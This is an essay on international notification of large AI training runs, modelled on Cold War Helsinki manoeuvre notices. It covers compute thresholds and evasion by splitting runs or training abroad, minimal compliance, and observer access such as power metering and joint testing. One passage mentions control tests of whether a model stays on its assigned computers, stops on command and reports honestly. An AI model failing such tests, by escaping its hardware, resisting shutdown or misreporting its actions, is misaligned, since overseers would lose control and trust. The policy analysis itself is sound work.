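Lawmakers have set two training-compute thresholds for AI. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶, as President Biden's revoked order did. An international notice based on either threshold would not have covered the model that caused the most alarm abroad.

DeepSeek made R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V3. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. By DeepSeek's figures, the post-training cost well under a tenth as much as V3, too little to bring the total up to either threshold. Under either threshold, China would have had nothing to announce before R1 sent Nvidia's shares down.

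A developer with a larger model could avoid notice by dividing the work. Suppose it plans to spend 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the American threshold, and reports each part as a separate run:

| Part | FLOP | Above 10²⁶ by itself? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| More pre-training on new data | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 7 × 10²⁵ | No | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
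| Second round of reinforcement learning | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | 3 × 10²⁶ |

If a developer splits a training run into parts that each fall below the threshold, none of them needs a notice. The developer would hardly have to lie, because engineers often pause a long run to change the data or settings, and the developer could plausibly say that one run ended at each pause. A lower threshold makes this harder. To stay under 10²⁵ with the same total compute, the developer would have to divide the work into at least 30 parts, and few outsiders would accept that these were separate projects.

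A developer could also wait until a model takes less computing to train. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. If that continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and a few weeks later it will fall below the European threshold as well. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so after two years the model could need anywhere from less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁵.

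The largest training runs do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run. If governments had asked for notice only of runs at least as large as GPT-4.5's, the request would probably not have covered GPT-5. Epoch expected this drop in training computing to be temporary, but a notification rule based on size could miss an important model in the meantime.

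A fixed threshold also catches more and more runs that nobody worries about. When European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. By comparison, the signatories of the Final Act together announced 23 manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops in the first three and a half years, or six or seven a year. Intelligence analysts can study seven notices a year closely, but they might stop reading them with care if they received a hundred, mostly about ordinary products.

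### Training in another country

In 1975 the area limit excluded most of the Soviet Union and all of North America. The Soviet Union used its interior extensively for exercises. A British defence minister told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact had held much larger exercises on Soviet territory than in Germany (Hansard, 1987). The limit still had some logic, since troops near a frontier can cross it much sooner than troops in Siberia.

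Distance doesn't matter in this way for a model, because its owner can copy it to another continent in a few hours. The Chinese government should worry as much about a training run in Texas as about one in Guam. The drafters of an AI rule would have no reason to include a 250-kilometre zone, but governments could accidentally create a much larger gap if each promised to announce only the runs on its own territory.

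Companies already train abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, carrying data to train a model on about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, and at the speed assumed earlier, 2,400 chips would take four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. This was therefore a modest site, and larger ones are available. American companies also build abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

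If the United States and China promised to announce only the training on their own soil, China would not have to announce the work in Malaysia. Neither would Malaysia, because it would not be a party to the promise. A rule based on the company's nationality would cover this case, but a company could avoid it by moving its head office or training through a foreign subsidiary. The simplest answer is for each government to announce every large run on its territory and every large run by its companies anywhere. Two governments might then announce the same run, which would do no harm and would give the recipient two accounts to compare.

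Making governments want to know would be harder. Chinese officials, already wary of American export controls, may prefer to have no record of runs on foreign chips. American officials may learn about such runs before Beijing does. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous cyber abilities. Such a rule would let Washington check some Chinese notices, but it would also encourage Chinese developers to rent from non-American companies.

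### Possible repairs

Governments could count the parts of a divided run together, so that developers couldn't avoid notification by splitting it. The natural test is whether each part begins with the parameters that the previous part produced. Each later part in the example does, so all four count towards one total. The developer would need to give notice before the second part, which takes the total past 10²⁶, or before the first if it had planned the whole series. California's law already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total.

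Under a rule based on descent, every small update to a model above the threshold would require its own notice. To avoid this, governments could ask for a new notice only when the developer had added a third of the original computing. The European Commission uses the same proportion to decide when a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for it. The rule would still miss distilled models, because they do not inherit the larger model's parameters. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million to train.

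Counting related activities together can also cause alarm. In 1975 NATO grouped its usual autumn exercises under one name, Autumn Forge, but still announced each manoeuvre separately. State Department analysts thought the common name may have made the exercises look larger than they were, and that this was the main reason for a burst of hostile Soviet commentary. A notice about AI training that gives both the size of the next part and the running total would be less likely to mislead than one that gives only one of those figures.

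The threshold could change each year, but governments would have to decide what it should track. If they fear any model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, by perhaps two-thirds a year. The number of notices would then grow very fast, because computing budgets are rising as the threshold falls. If governments mainly fear being left behind, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. Kumar and Manning found that a limit set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year up to 2028. That number is manageable, and a limit of this kind better fits the purpose of notice between rivals. However, governments would first have to agree on the size of the largest run, which its developer may not have disclosed.

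Thresholds could also depend on what a model can do. *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004) cites a distinction that the German analyst Christoph Bertram drew in 1978. Traditional arms control deals with military inputs, such as men, tanks and missiles. Bertram wanted more attention to outputs, meaning what a state could do with those forces, such as launch a surprise attack. For a training run, FLOP is an input and the model's skill at breaking into computers is an output.

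Rivals care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before training it, so a capability test cannot trigger notice of a training run. It could trigger the later notice, due when the developer first uses the model internally. But the developer would run the test, and the United States and China would have to agree on its contents without teaching each other how to attack. The result would also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompting and access to tools. They estimated that most of these techniques helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing, usually at less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that failed the test could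 therefore pass it a few months later without any new training.

A rule could also count equipment instead of runs. Biden's order required reports on any cluster in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. Another possible measure is electricity. On the earlier assumptions, a 100-megawatt site could power between 50,000 and 71,000 chips and complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about six to eight weeks. Electricity is the only trigger on the list that a rival could check without the developer's help, because outsiders can estimate a site's power. But a list of sites wouldn't show which runs took place there, and developers can train a model across several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models in 2023. Such a list would therefore be useful alongside notices of runs, but a poor replacement for them.

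### The case for a crude number

Each repair complicates the rule and gives lawyers more to dispute. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but think computing is still a good first filter because developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training begins. They would use other evidence to decide what to do about the runs it selects.

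For notice between states, Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger than Hooker's. Hooker's objection is strongest when crossing the threshold brings heavy duties, because a bad threshold then imposes those duties on harmless models and exempts dangerous ones. A notice only requires the developer to fill in a short form, so an unnecessary one is a small burden, and governments can tolerate a threshold that is somewhat too low.

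A crude number is also easier for states to agree on. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers often settle on a round number or an obvious landmark because each expects the other to do so. The Final Act's threshold of 25,000 troops had no special military significance, but every general staff could apply it. A capability test that measured danger more exactly would be less useful than a crude number if Washington and Beijing could not agree on the results.

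The weakness of this reply is that a crude number also applied to Zapad 2017, and the dispute was about what to count towards the figure of 13,000, not the figure itself. That question is harder in AI, because it is harder to tell where a training run begins and ends than where an exercise does. Negotiators should therefore put more effort into defining a run than into setting the threshold. A workable rule might cover any model whose total training compute, including that of the model it began from, will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, wherever the developer trains it, with a fixed date each year for revising the number.

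Even a good definition will leave some activities close to the threshold, and how governments report them will depend on what they want. In 1976, when Moscow wanted a good record of compliance, it announced two exercises that the State Department thought might have involved well under 25,000 men, too few to require notice. Four decades later, when relations had broken down after Russia's seizure of Crimea, Moscow helped to declare an exercise at 300 men under a limit, and its neighbours had to guess at any troops left out of the declaration.

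## How little a notice can say

A government that accepts that an activity needs a notice still decides how much to write in it. Minimal compliance means keeping the letter of a promise while giving others as little useful information as the promise allows. The Final Act made this easy because a government could state a manoeuvre's general purpose in two or three words, and it owed details beyond a short list of facts only "if possible".

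### Counting the notices

The simplest measure of how states behaved is the number of manoeuvres they announced, but the published totals differ. *The Belgrade Meeting within the Follow-up of the CSCE* (Acimovic, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1977) contains two totals, one from the Yugoslav scholar Ljubivoje Acimovic and a higher one from the Norwegian Holst. The British defence secretary, Fred Mulley, gave a third, which counted only large manoeuvres (Hansard, 1978).

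| Announced from August 1975 to | Size | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Neutral and non-aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1977 (Acimovic) | Any | 13 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| May 1977 (Holst) | Any | 14 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| March 1978 (Mulley) | Above 25,000 troops | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

Holst listed each manoeuvre, so most of the gap between the first two rows can be traced. He included two Hungarian exercises of 10,000 and 15,000 men. Hungary had announced the first a day before it began and the second on the day itself, so Acimovic may have thought they did not qualify. Holst also included a Soviet exercise of March 1977 and an American one due in May. Acimovic probably counted too early to include them. Neither total includes twelve smaller manoeuvres that Yugoslavia and Italy had announced only to each other.

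Mulley's row depends on whether Soviet exercises of "about 25,000" men count as large or small. Acimovic thought about two-thirds of his 21 manoeuvres were below the threshold. By Holst's figures, 11 of them clearly were, and the share comes close to two-thirds only if the two Soviet exercises of 1976 also count as small. Mulley almost certainly counted exercises of about 25,000 as large, because by May 1977 the Warsaw Pact had announced only one that was clearly larger, a Polish exercise of 35,000.

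His figure for NATO is harder to explain. NATO's own study counted thirteen large allied manoeuvres by February 1979, and only one autumn, the usual season for them, fell between the two counts. His officials may have counted linked exercises as one. At least one NATO notice in 1975 covered two exercises, so the number of notices would differ from the number of manoeuvres anyway.

NATO's lead in the first two rows does not mean that it held more exercises. Holst put it down to Western governments' greater willingness to announce small ones. Nor do the totals show how much anybody learned, since Hungary's same-day message counts for as much as a detailed notice sent weeks ahead. (Holst's list also has Reforger 75, at 53,000 men, so the American idea of calling the airlift a "movement" did not keep it out of the notices that year.)

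### Giving notice to improve the record

On Sunday 4 January 1976, the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign military attachés and told them about Kavkaz, an exercise that would start exactly 21 days later. An army corps of "about 25,000 troops" would take part, in the Soviet Union's Transcaucasian military district. The US State Department found the notice considerably less informative than Western ones, but it contained every item the Final Act prescribed. Soviet officials apparently chose a Sunday because telling the attachés on the previous working day would have given them more than the minimum warning.

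The State Department suspected that Kavkaz and Sever, which followed in June, were too small to need a notice. Moscow may have announced them only to improve its record. The analysts thought Kavkaz was a compromise in which the foreign ministry got an exercise to announce and the defence ministry picked an ordinary one in a minor district, where foreigners would learn little of value.

This is an informed guess, and the analysts wrote only that the exercises "could have been" smaller. The word "about" might also have been a reply to Western newspapers that had accused the Warsaw Pact of shrinking its exercises. A cautious government unsure how many troops would finally take part would also have sent a notice.

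Moscow's use of the two notices is better documented. In March 1976 Soviet radio told foreign listeners that the country was carrying out the Helsinki agreements "scrupulously and exactly". In October Brezhnev told the party's Central Committee that the measures had helped to calm Europe. The State Department expected him to argue at the Belgrade review meeting that the measures worked well and needed no changes, using a good record under a weak rule to head off Western proposals for a lower threshold or more observers.

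Governments could do the same with training runs. Suppose a country has ten runs above the threshold, announces nine of them, and also announces 30 small runs that didn't require notice. It has announced 39 of 40 runs, or nearly 98%, but only 90% of those the rule covers, and the missing one may be the run its rivals most wanted to know about. A review meeting should therefore ignore the surplus notices when it judges compliance. It would still need an independent estimate of how many large runs there had been.

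### Zapad-81

The Soviet Union held the Zapad-81 exercise in the western part of its territory from 4 to 12 September 1981, while Solidarity was holding its first national congress in Poland. It gave notice beforehand but invited no observers. Humphrey Atkins, a British government minister, said the following February that the notice was "only in the most general terms" and lacked the detail that the Final Act specified for a major manoeuvre (Hansard, 1982). He took his estimate of about 100,000 troops from Soviet press reports, which implies that the notice didn't include a number.

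The NATO allies were milder as a group. In their confidential review of November 1981, NATO officials called the exercise the most noteworthy security event of the previous months and recorded "a controversy" over whether the notice was complete, but gave no finding of their own in the general assessment. President Reagan went further in January 1984, when he reported to Congress on Soviet non-compliance with arms-control agreements and listed the Zapad-81 notice as a violation of a political commitment.

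Western governments asked Moscow for more information, but according to Atkins it provided none. Soviet commentators had a general defence, but it was a poor one for Zapad-81. The magazine *New Times* had argued in October 1975 that all the measures were voluntary and none required automatic implementation. But the Soviet Union had chosen to send a notice, and the Final Act specifies what a notice "will" contain.

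Soviet newspapers published a figure, so secrecy does not explain the omission very well, unless they published it only after the exercise had begun. The vagueness may have helped put pressure on Poland. Holst had asked in 1977, in Acimovic and colleagues, whether a government could use official notices against a neighbour in this way. A large exercise takes a long time to stage, but a government can send a notice at once and frighten people immediately. The notice announced something big near Poland but gave no figure, so the Poles had to imagine the size. Holst also thought that too little information could damage confidence more than none, because recipients start to wonder what the sender is hiding.

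Moscow's later notices were better. On 6 June 1984, it gave 22 days' notice that 60,000 Soviet troops would exercise in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the southern Baltic from 28 June to 5 July (Hansard, 1984). There were again no observers. East–West relations were no better than in 1981, so they cannot explain the change. Western criticism may have had some effect. Moscow also had a new reason to look cooperative, since the Stockholm conference on stricter measures had opened that January.

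### A notice for a training run

The Final Act's list can apply to AI almost unchanged. The table shows two completed versions for an invented American developer that plans to begin pre-training on 1 March 2027.

| Field | Bare notice | Full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Run 27-1 | The developer's own name for the run, and the earlier model that the new one will replace |
| General purpose | Development of a general-purpose model | Successor to a commercial assistant, for public release in the autumn; no training for offensive cyber operations |
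| Parties | A company in the United States | The developer, the owner of the data centre, and any government body that is paying |
| Type and scale | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Pre-training from random parameters; 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 120,000 chips, 1.5 times the developer's largest run so far |
| Place | United States | A named data centre in Texas |
| Period | First half of 2027 | 1 March to about 12 May, then reinforcement learning until August |

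The bare notice would satisfy a rule that copied the wording of the 1975 Final Act, but not the spirit of the Act. A Chinese analyst would learn only what they already knew, that some American company was going to train a large model in the next few months.

The full notice is much more useful, but its fields differ in what they give away and in how far anyone could check them:

| Field (full version) | What a rival learns about intent | What helps it catch up or do harm | Could it check? |
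|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Little, but it can match the notice to later ones and to a released model | Almost nothing | Yes, after release |
| General purpose | A good deal, if true | The developer's product plans | Hardly; the same model has many uses |
| Parties | Whether an army or intelligence service is involved | Whom to spy on or recruit from | Partly, from contracts and company accounts |
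| Type and scale | Whether this is an ordinary step or a leap | How much computing a given ability takes, and which methods the developer is betting on | Chips and power roughly; the use made of them, no |
| Place | Little | Where to aim sabotage, spying or export controls | Yes, from satellite pictures |
| Period | Whether the run is part of a sudden rush | How long it has to respond | Only if the site has no other work |

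The Final Act's form of notice suits training runs less well than it suited manoeuvres, mainly because the details that would most reassure a rival, a run's purpose and the parties involved, are hard to check. The run's location is easy to check but would not reassure anyone. In 1975 a neighbour could judge much of the danger from the number of troops and the area of the manoeuvre. Both were easy to check, and states gave up little by revealing them.

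Some fields are also easier than others for a sender to leave incomplete. Britain could complain about Zapad-81 because a missing number is obvious, but almost any phrase can pass as a description of purpose. The drafters could improve that field by asking questions with definite answers, such as whether a military or intelligence agency is paying for the run, or whether the developer intends to release the model. A government can still lie, but if the lie comes out, other governments can quote the specific answer that was false.

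Holst wanted states' military notices to describe heavy equipment as well as troops, and to mention links between a manoeuvre and others before or after it. Both suggestions fit AI well. For a training run, the second would mean naming the model the run starts from and saying whether more rounds of training will follow. That is a small burden on the developer and makes it harder to pass off one large project as several small ones.

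### Why states refuse to expose themselves

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why a state can refuse transparency even when an agreement would save both sides money. Before trusting a limit on weapons, each side has to see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but the same information may reveal the other's weaknesses. If the least transparency that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this obstacle in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

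Their theory is about limits, which need more transparency than notices because a state has to prove that its total is below a ceiling. Notices under the Final Act covered only the next exercise, so states didn't have to agree on troop totals. At the Vienna talks on troop reductions, which began in the 1970s, the two alliances argued for years about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

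Some Soviet officers objected even to that. The US State Department reported that the Soviet delegation's military advisers saw advance notice as a trick to help the West place its intelligence-gathering equipment. Their concern was reasonable, because someone who knows the date and area of an exercise knows where to listen. Naming a data centre in a notice would raise the same worry.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to sort the harmful details from the harmless ones. They look at joint research on AI safety, and ask of each subject whether cooperation could:

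- advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere
- help the rival more than oneself
- expose other secrets
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software

Research on verifying claims about AI and on common protocols appears less risky than shared computing infrastructure or joint testing of models. Methods for confirming how much computing a run used seem unlikely to advance the technology.

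The amount of computing is a little more sensitive than the method for confirming it. Suppose that the invented run produces a good model, and that a Chinese developer needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to get similar results. The developer would learn from the notice that somebody had done it with a third of the computing, so a better method existed and was worth looking for, though it would not learn what the method was. The type of training can be a stronger hint. From an American notice of an unusually large reinforcement-learning run in early 2024, every competitor would have learned where to look several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

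States have dealt with this problem before by limiting the detail they reveal. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with cameras of an agreed type that did not exceed a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues cite the treaty as a case where states agreed in advance how much others could see. A notice could do the same by giving the scale in bands, each twice as wide as the last: 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on. A rival that had guessed the invented run at anything between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP could then narrow its uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of two. The Chinese developer could conclude only that the Americans had needed between a little over a fifth and a little under half of its own computing.

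A workable notice would therefore probably fall between the two versions. It would list the developer, the model the new one replaces, the kind of run, the band, the country, the starting date, the expected length and any military funding. It would leave out the site, the number of chips, the data and the methods. Rivals could check less of it than of the full notice, but governments might actually agree to send it.

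### What companies already volunteer

Companies once voluntarily published far more than this, though only after training. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the total training compute (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP). The rule of thumb for pre-training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so readers could check that the figures agreed. Three years later, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

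Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want American companies to return to the older habit. They argue that the leading developers in the United States and China already understand most of the general technical measures, so publishing these would hardly change the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and they do not want a law to force such disclosure. If they are right about the general measures, a band for computing should be safe to share, but their exception covers much of what the full notice would reveal about methods.

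DeepSeek has been more open than most of its American competitors. In its report on V3, the model on which R1 was built, it gave the number and type of chips (2,048 of Nvidia's H800s), the hours they ran and a cost of about $5.6 million for the training run. It also warned that the cost did not include earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the figure without the warning, as if it were the cost of building such a model from scratch. An accurate number can mislead readers who do not know what it covers, so a notice that gives the scale of a training run should also state which stages of training the figure includes.

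OpenAI came close to issuing notices of its own in August 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the run restarted on 28 August.

Outsiders could learn from those statements that the run existed, what kind of training it used and how it ranked among OpenAI's projects. As reported, the statements did not include the amount of computing, the site or the finishing date. "Largest" compares the run with earlier ones whose size OpenAI does not publish, so a foreign government could tell that a bigger run was coming but not how much bigger. That uncertainty may alarm a government inclined to assume the worst more than a number would.

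Under a 21-day rule, notice of a restart on 28 August would have been due on 7 August, before OpenAI had made the pause public. The Final Act's exception for activities arranged at short notice could cover this, but a form for training runs should also have a line for corrections, so that a government can update its notice if a run is delayed, suspended or changed in size.

OpenAI also had a reason to publicise this run. It was under heavy criticism, and news of a pause made it look careful, much as the notices of Kavkaz and Sever made the Soviet Union look compliant. That does not make the statements untrue. But OpenAI had not promised such news, so it could say nothing about the next run without breaking its word.

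### The case for thin notices

A government that has promised even a notice with little detail has less freedom than a company that volunteers one, which is the best argument for accepting a modest form at the start. Officials have to learn to collect the facts, clear them and send them on time. This took the Soviets about five months, a delay the US State Department attributed partly to stalling by the defence ministry after it lost influence over the final negotiations. Once Soviet officials had a procedure, they used it again for Sever in June.

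The notices also build up a record that lets other countries compare runs over time. One notice of a run in the band from 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP reveals little about a country's plans. Ten such notices over three years would show how often the country did large runs and how fast they were growing, and an eleventh run eight times larger would stand out. A rival relying on its own intelligence would have to spend more to get the same picture and would be less sure of it.

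Most importantly, a fixed list lets other governments say exactly what is missing from a notice, as Britain did over Zapad-81. Holst expected such pressure to work gradually. He thought states that gave more than the minimum could embarrass the others into following, provided they coordinated and publicised what they did.

Detailed notices can also arouse suspicion. State Department analysts thought that the frequency and detail of Western notices in the autumn of 1975 had made Moscow suspect that NATO was trying to rush it into accepting Western practice as the standard. Holst's 1977 proposals included a threshold of 10,000 troops and 60 days' notice, but states did not tighten the Helsinki terms for another nine years. By then they were tired of notices that contained little information. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Stockholm rules required each government to announce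 by 15 November the larger exercises it planned for the following year.

Nine years is a long time in AI, so negotiators would do better to settle the awkward fields at the start. If the first form asks only for a "general purpose" and a country, a government can fill it in faithfully for years and reveal almost nothing. Adding a band, a starting date and a yes-or-no question about military funding would barely lengthen the form, and a blank in any of those fields would be as obvious as the missing number in the notice of Zapad-81.

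## Observers who attend by invitation

Even a complete notice is only the sender's account of its plans. Under the Final Act, foreign officers could compare that account with the exercise up close only if the host invited them. Darilek traces confidence-building measures partly to European armies that invited foreign officers to their exercises before the First World War. The signatories of 1975 put this custom in writing and left the host in charge of the visit, including the guest list and conditions. The host had to provide suitable facilities and hospitality, and to give as much warning as was convenient. It could also announce a large manoeuvre without inviting anyone, because the Act did not link invitations to notices.

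### Who invited whom

According to NATO, by February 1979 the allies had invited observers to nine of their thirteen large manoeuvres (69%) and the Warsaw Pact to five of its nine (56%). The guest lists differed more than these shares did. NATO hosts usually invited all or most of the signatories, although for exercises in West Germany they accepted only representatives already accredited in Bonn. East German and Polish delegates complained about that restriction at the Belgrade meeting. Until the second half of 1977, Warsaw Pact hosts mostly invited a few states close to the exercise area. NATO officials thought this might reflect a Soviet argument from the CSCE negotiations, that only neighbours needed reassurance.

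Warsaw Pact governments were also reluctant to send observers. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, NATO countries had invited Warsaw Pact observers five times by July 1977, and none had come. Warsaw Pact observers did attend Swiss, Yugoslav and Swedish manoeuvres. The answer dates the Swiss exercise to November 1976, probably a mistake for 1975, since NATO (1975) recorded that Romania had accepted a Swiss invitation. NATO officials suspected that Warsaw Pact governments did not want to seem to approve of exercises that their own propaganda attacked. The Soviet Union first accepted a NATO invitation later in 1977.

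In 1978 the Soviet Union invited American observers for the first time, according to the US Department of State's *Fifth Semiannual Report on the Implementation of the Helsinki Final Act* (1978), apparently to an exercise near Minsk in February. Between June and December it held two large manoeuvres without observers, while NATO invited observers to three of its four. NATO's exception, Bold Guard, was the largest of the four, with 65,000 troops. One of the two Soviet exercises took place in East Germany in July. The Soviet authorities had said beforehand, without giving a reason, that they would invite no observers, and a British minister, quoted in Hansard (1978), could reply only that such invitations were voluntary. Western experts cited in The Press' *Russians keep exercise secret* (1978) pointed to the sensitivity of the area, where they expected the first fighting in any European war.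 NATO officials noticed that the Soviet Union had so far avoided inviting observers to any of its manoeuvres on another state's territory, which were the ones closest to NATO's own troops.

The Warsaw Pact last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979, according to Hansard (1984), although NATO countries still invited observers to most of theirs. In 1985, a minister said in Hansard that the British Ministry of Defence had sent three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres under the Final Act, two in 1978 and one in 1979. No NATO country had done better since then.

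### A few hours and a demonstration

Observers who attended Warsaw Pact exercises often saw little. According to NATO's study, in many cases they had only a few hours, received poor briefings and could not move about freely. Their hosts showed them demonstrations instead of the real exercise, which kept them from understanding its purpose. At NATO exercises, observers had 8 or 10 hours in some cases and 40 in others. They had experienced escorts, spoke to commanders and troops, and could use binoculars and sometimes cameras.

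This is one alliance's view of the other, but neutral delegates at Belgrade, especially the Swiss, made the same criticism of the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet delegation answered by describing in detail how it had treated observers at one exercise in July 1977. When Western delegations proposed that hosts should provide maps, transport, binoculars and reasonable freedom of movement under escort, East European delegates said this would infringe the host's right to set the conditions, and complained that the West was preoccupied with minor technical matters such as binoculars. Conditions improved only slightly. In 1978 NATO reported that the Soviet Union had invited more allied observers than before to one exercise but had again severely restricted what they could do.

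Even on a poor visit, an officer could confirm that troops were exercising in the announced place at the announced time, recognise the types of unit on show, and judge from the traffic and the camps whether the stated number was plausible. American officers who visited the Minsk area in 1987 saw no headquarters, command posts or communications units, but the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that after two days they were satisfied that the exercise was no larger than the Soviet Union had said. Their visit was an inspection under the stricter rules of 1986, so they did not need an invitation.

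Observers could make it harder for a state to give notice of a small force and field a very large one, but they could not see intent, any more than Western analysts could in 1968.

### What there is to see in a training run

The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Wants East, West at Exercises* reports that in 1985 a West German diplomat wanted observers of an exercise to have a map of the area, a list of all activities, the chance to talk to commanders and soldiers of every rank, and practical means of monitoring the exercise. A visitor to a data centre would need rough equivalents of all these, because the building reveals little. The map would show which machines belong to the run. The list would be the scheduler's log, which records how many chips each job used and for how long. The visitor would talk to engineers instead of commanders and soldiers, and would monitor the run by testing the model.

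A log is a file that the developer can edit, so the visitor would want something to compare it with. The obvious choice is the electricity meter. Take the invented American run from the specimen notice, with 120,000 chips running for 72 days:

- chip-hours: 120,000 × 72 × 24 ≈ 207 million
- electricity at 1.4 kilowatts per chip: about 290 million kilowatt-hours
- electricity at 2 kilowatts per chip: about 415 million kilowatt-hours

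A meter reading of 415 million kilowatt-hours could mean that the log is complete and the chips use a lot of power. But if the chips need only 1.4 kilowatts each, the site could have run another 51,000 of them that are missing from the log. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 72 days, enough for a secret run above the American threshold. The visitor could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how much power a few racks use, if the host allowed it.

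The pattern of power use also offers a clue to whether a site is training a model or serving customers. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause at the same time to exchange results, so the site's power use dips and recovers. Serving customers' requests produces a smoother curve that follows the time of day. But engineers sometimes run pointless calculations during the dips to protect the electricity grid, which would also hide the pattern.

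None of this would show what the model is learning. For that an observer needs the developer's test results, the staff or the model itself, and the options become more revealing in roughly this order:

| Form of access | What the observer gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data centre | A look at the halls and chips, and perhaps the meter | An upper limit on the computing | What the chips are doing, and for whom |
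| Briefing on safety tests | The developer's results and answers from its staff | What the developer is willing to claim about the model | Whether the results are complete |
| Joint testing of a finished model | The model's answers to questions that both sides accept | Some of what it can do, and how it behaves under test | Whether the developer uses this same version, and what it does with other tools |
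| Evaluator inside the developer during training | Logs, staff and saved versions of the model as it develops | Whether the run fits its description, and when a dangerous ability appears | How the owner will use or retrain the model |

A site visit is the closest equivalent to a day spent observing a military manoeuvre, but it is the least useful of the four for AI. A briefing requires almost nothing of the host, but it adds little to a well-written notice beyond the chance to ask questions.

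### Testing a model together

Joint testing is the first option that lets foreign observers learn something about the model without relying on the developer's word. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and does not hand over the weights. The observers send the model questions or tasks and record what it does.

Allies already work this way. Bucknall and colleagues note that the American and British AI safety institutes do joint safety research and testing, and that in late 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivals would have more to fear, partly because test questions can reveal sensitive knowledge. A good test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon reveals what the testers know about building one. Tests of whether a model can be controlled are safer to share. They check whether it stays on the computers it has been assigned, stops when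 told to, and reports honestly what it has done. They would also suit the dialogue between the United States and China, since Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a subject the two sides need to discuss.

However, China would get more new information than the United States from a straight exchange of invitations. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American officials can test those models without asking anyone. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and published an evaluation. Chinese officials cannot do the same with most of the leading American models, because their developers do not publish the weights. American negotiators would therefore probably want something extra in return, such as access to Chinese models before release or to unpublished ones.

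### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the deepest form of access in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory with continuing access to the training process. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the evaluator would have an employee's access while a model was in development. Agreed checkpoints would take effect when the model showed certain dangerous abilities. No American regulation required any of this at the time. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

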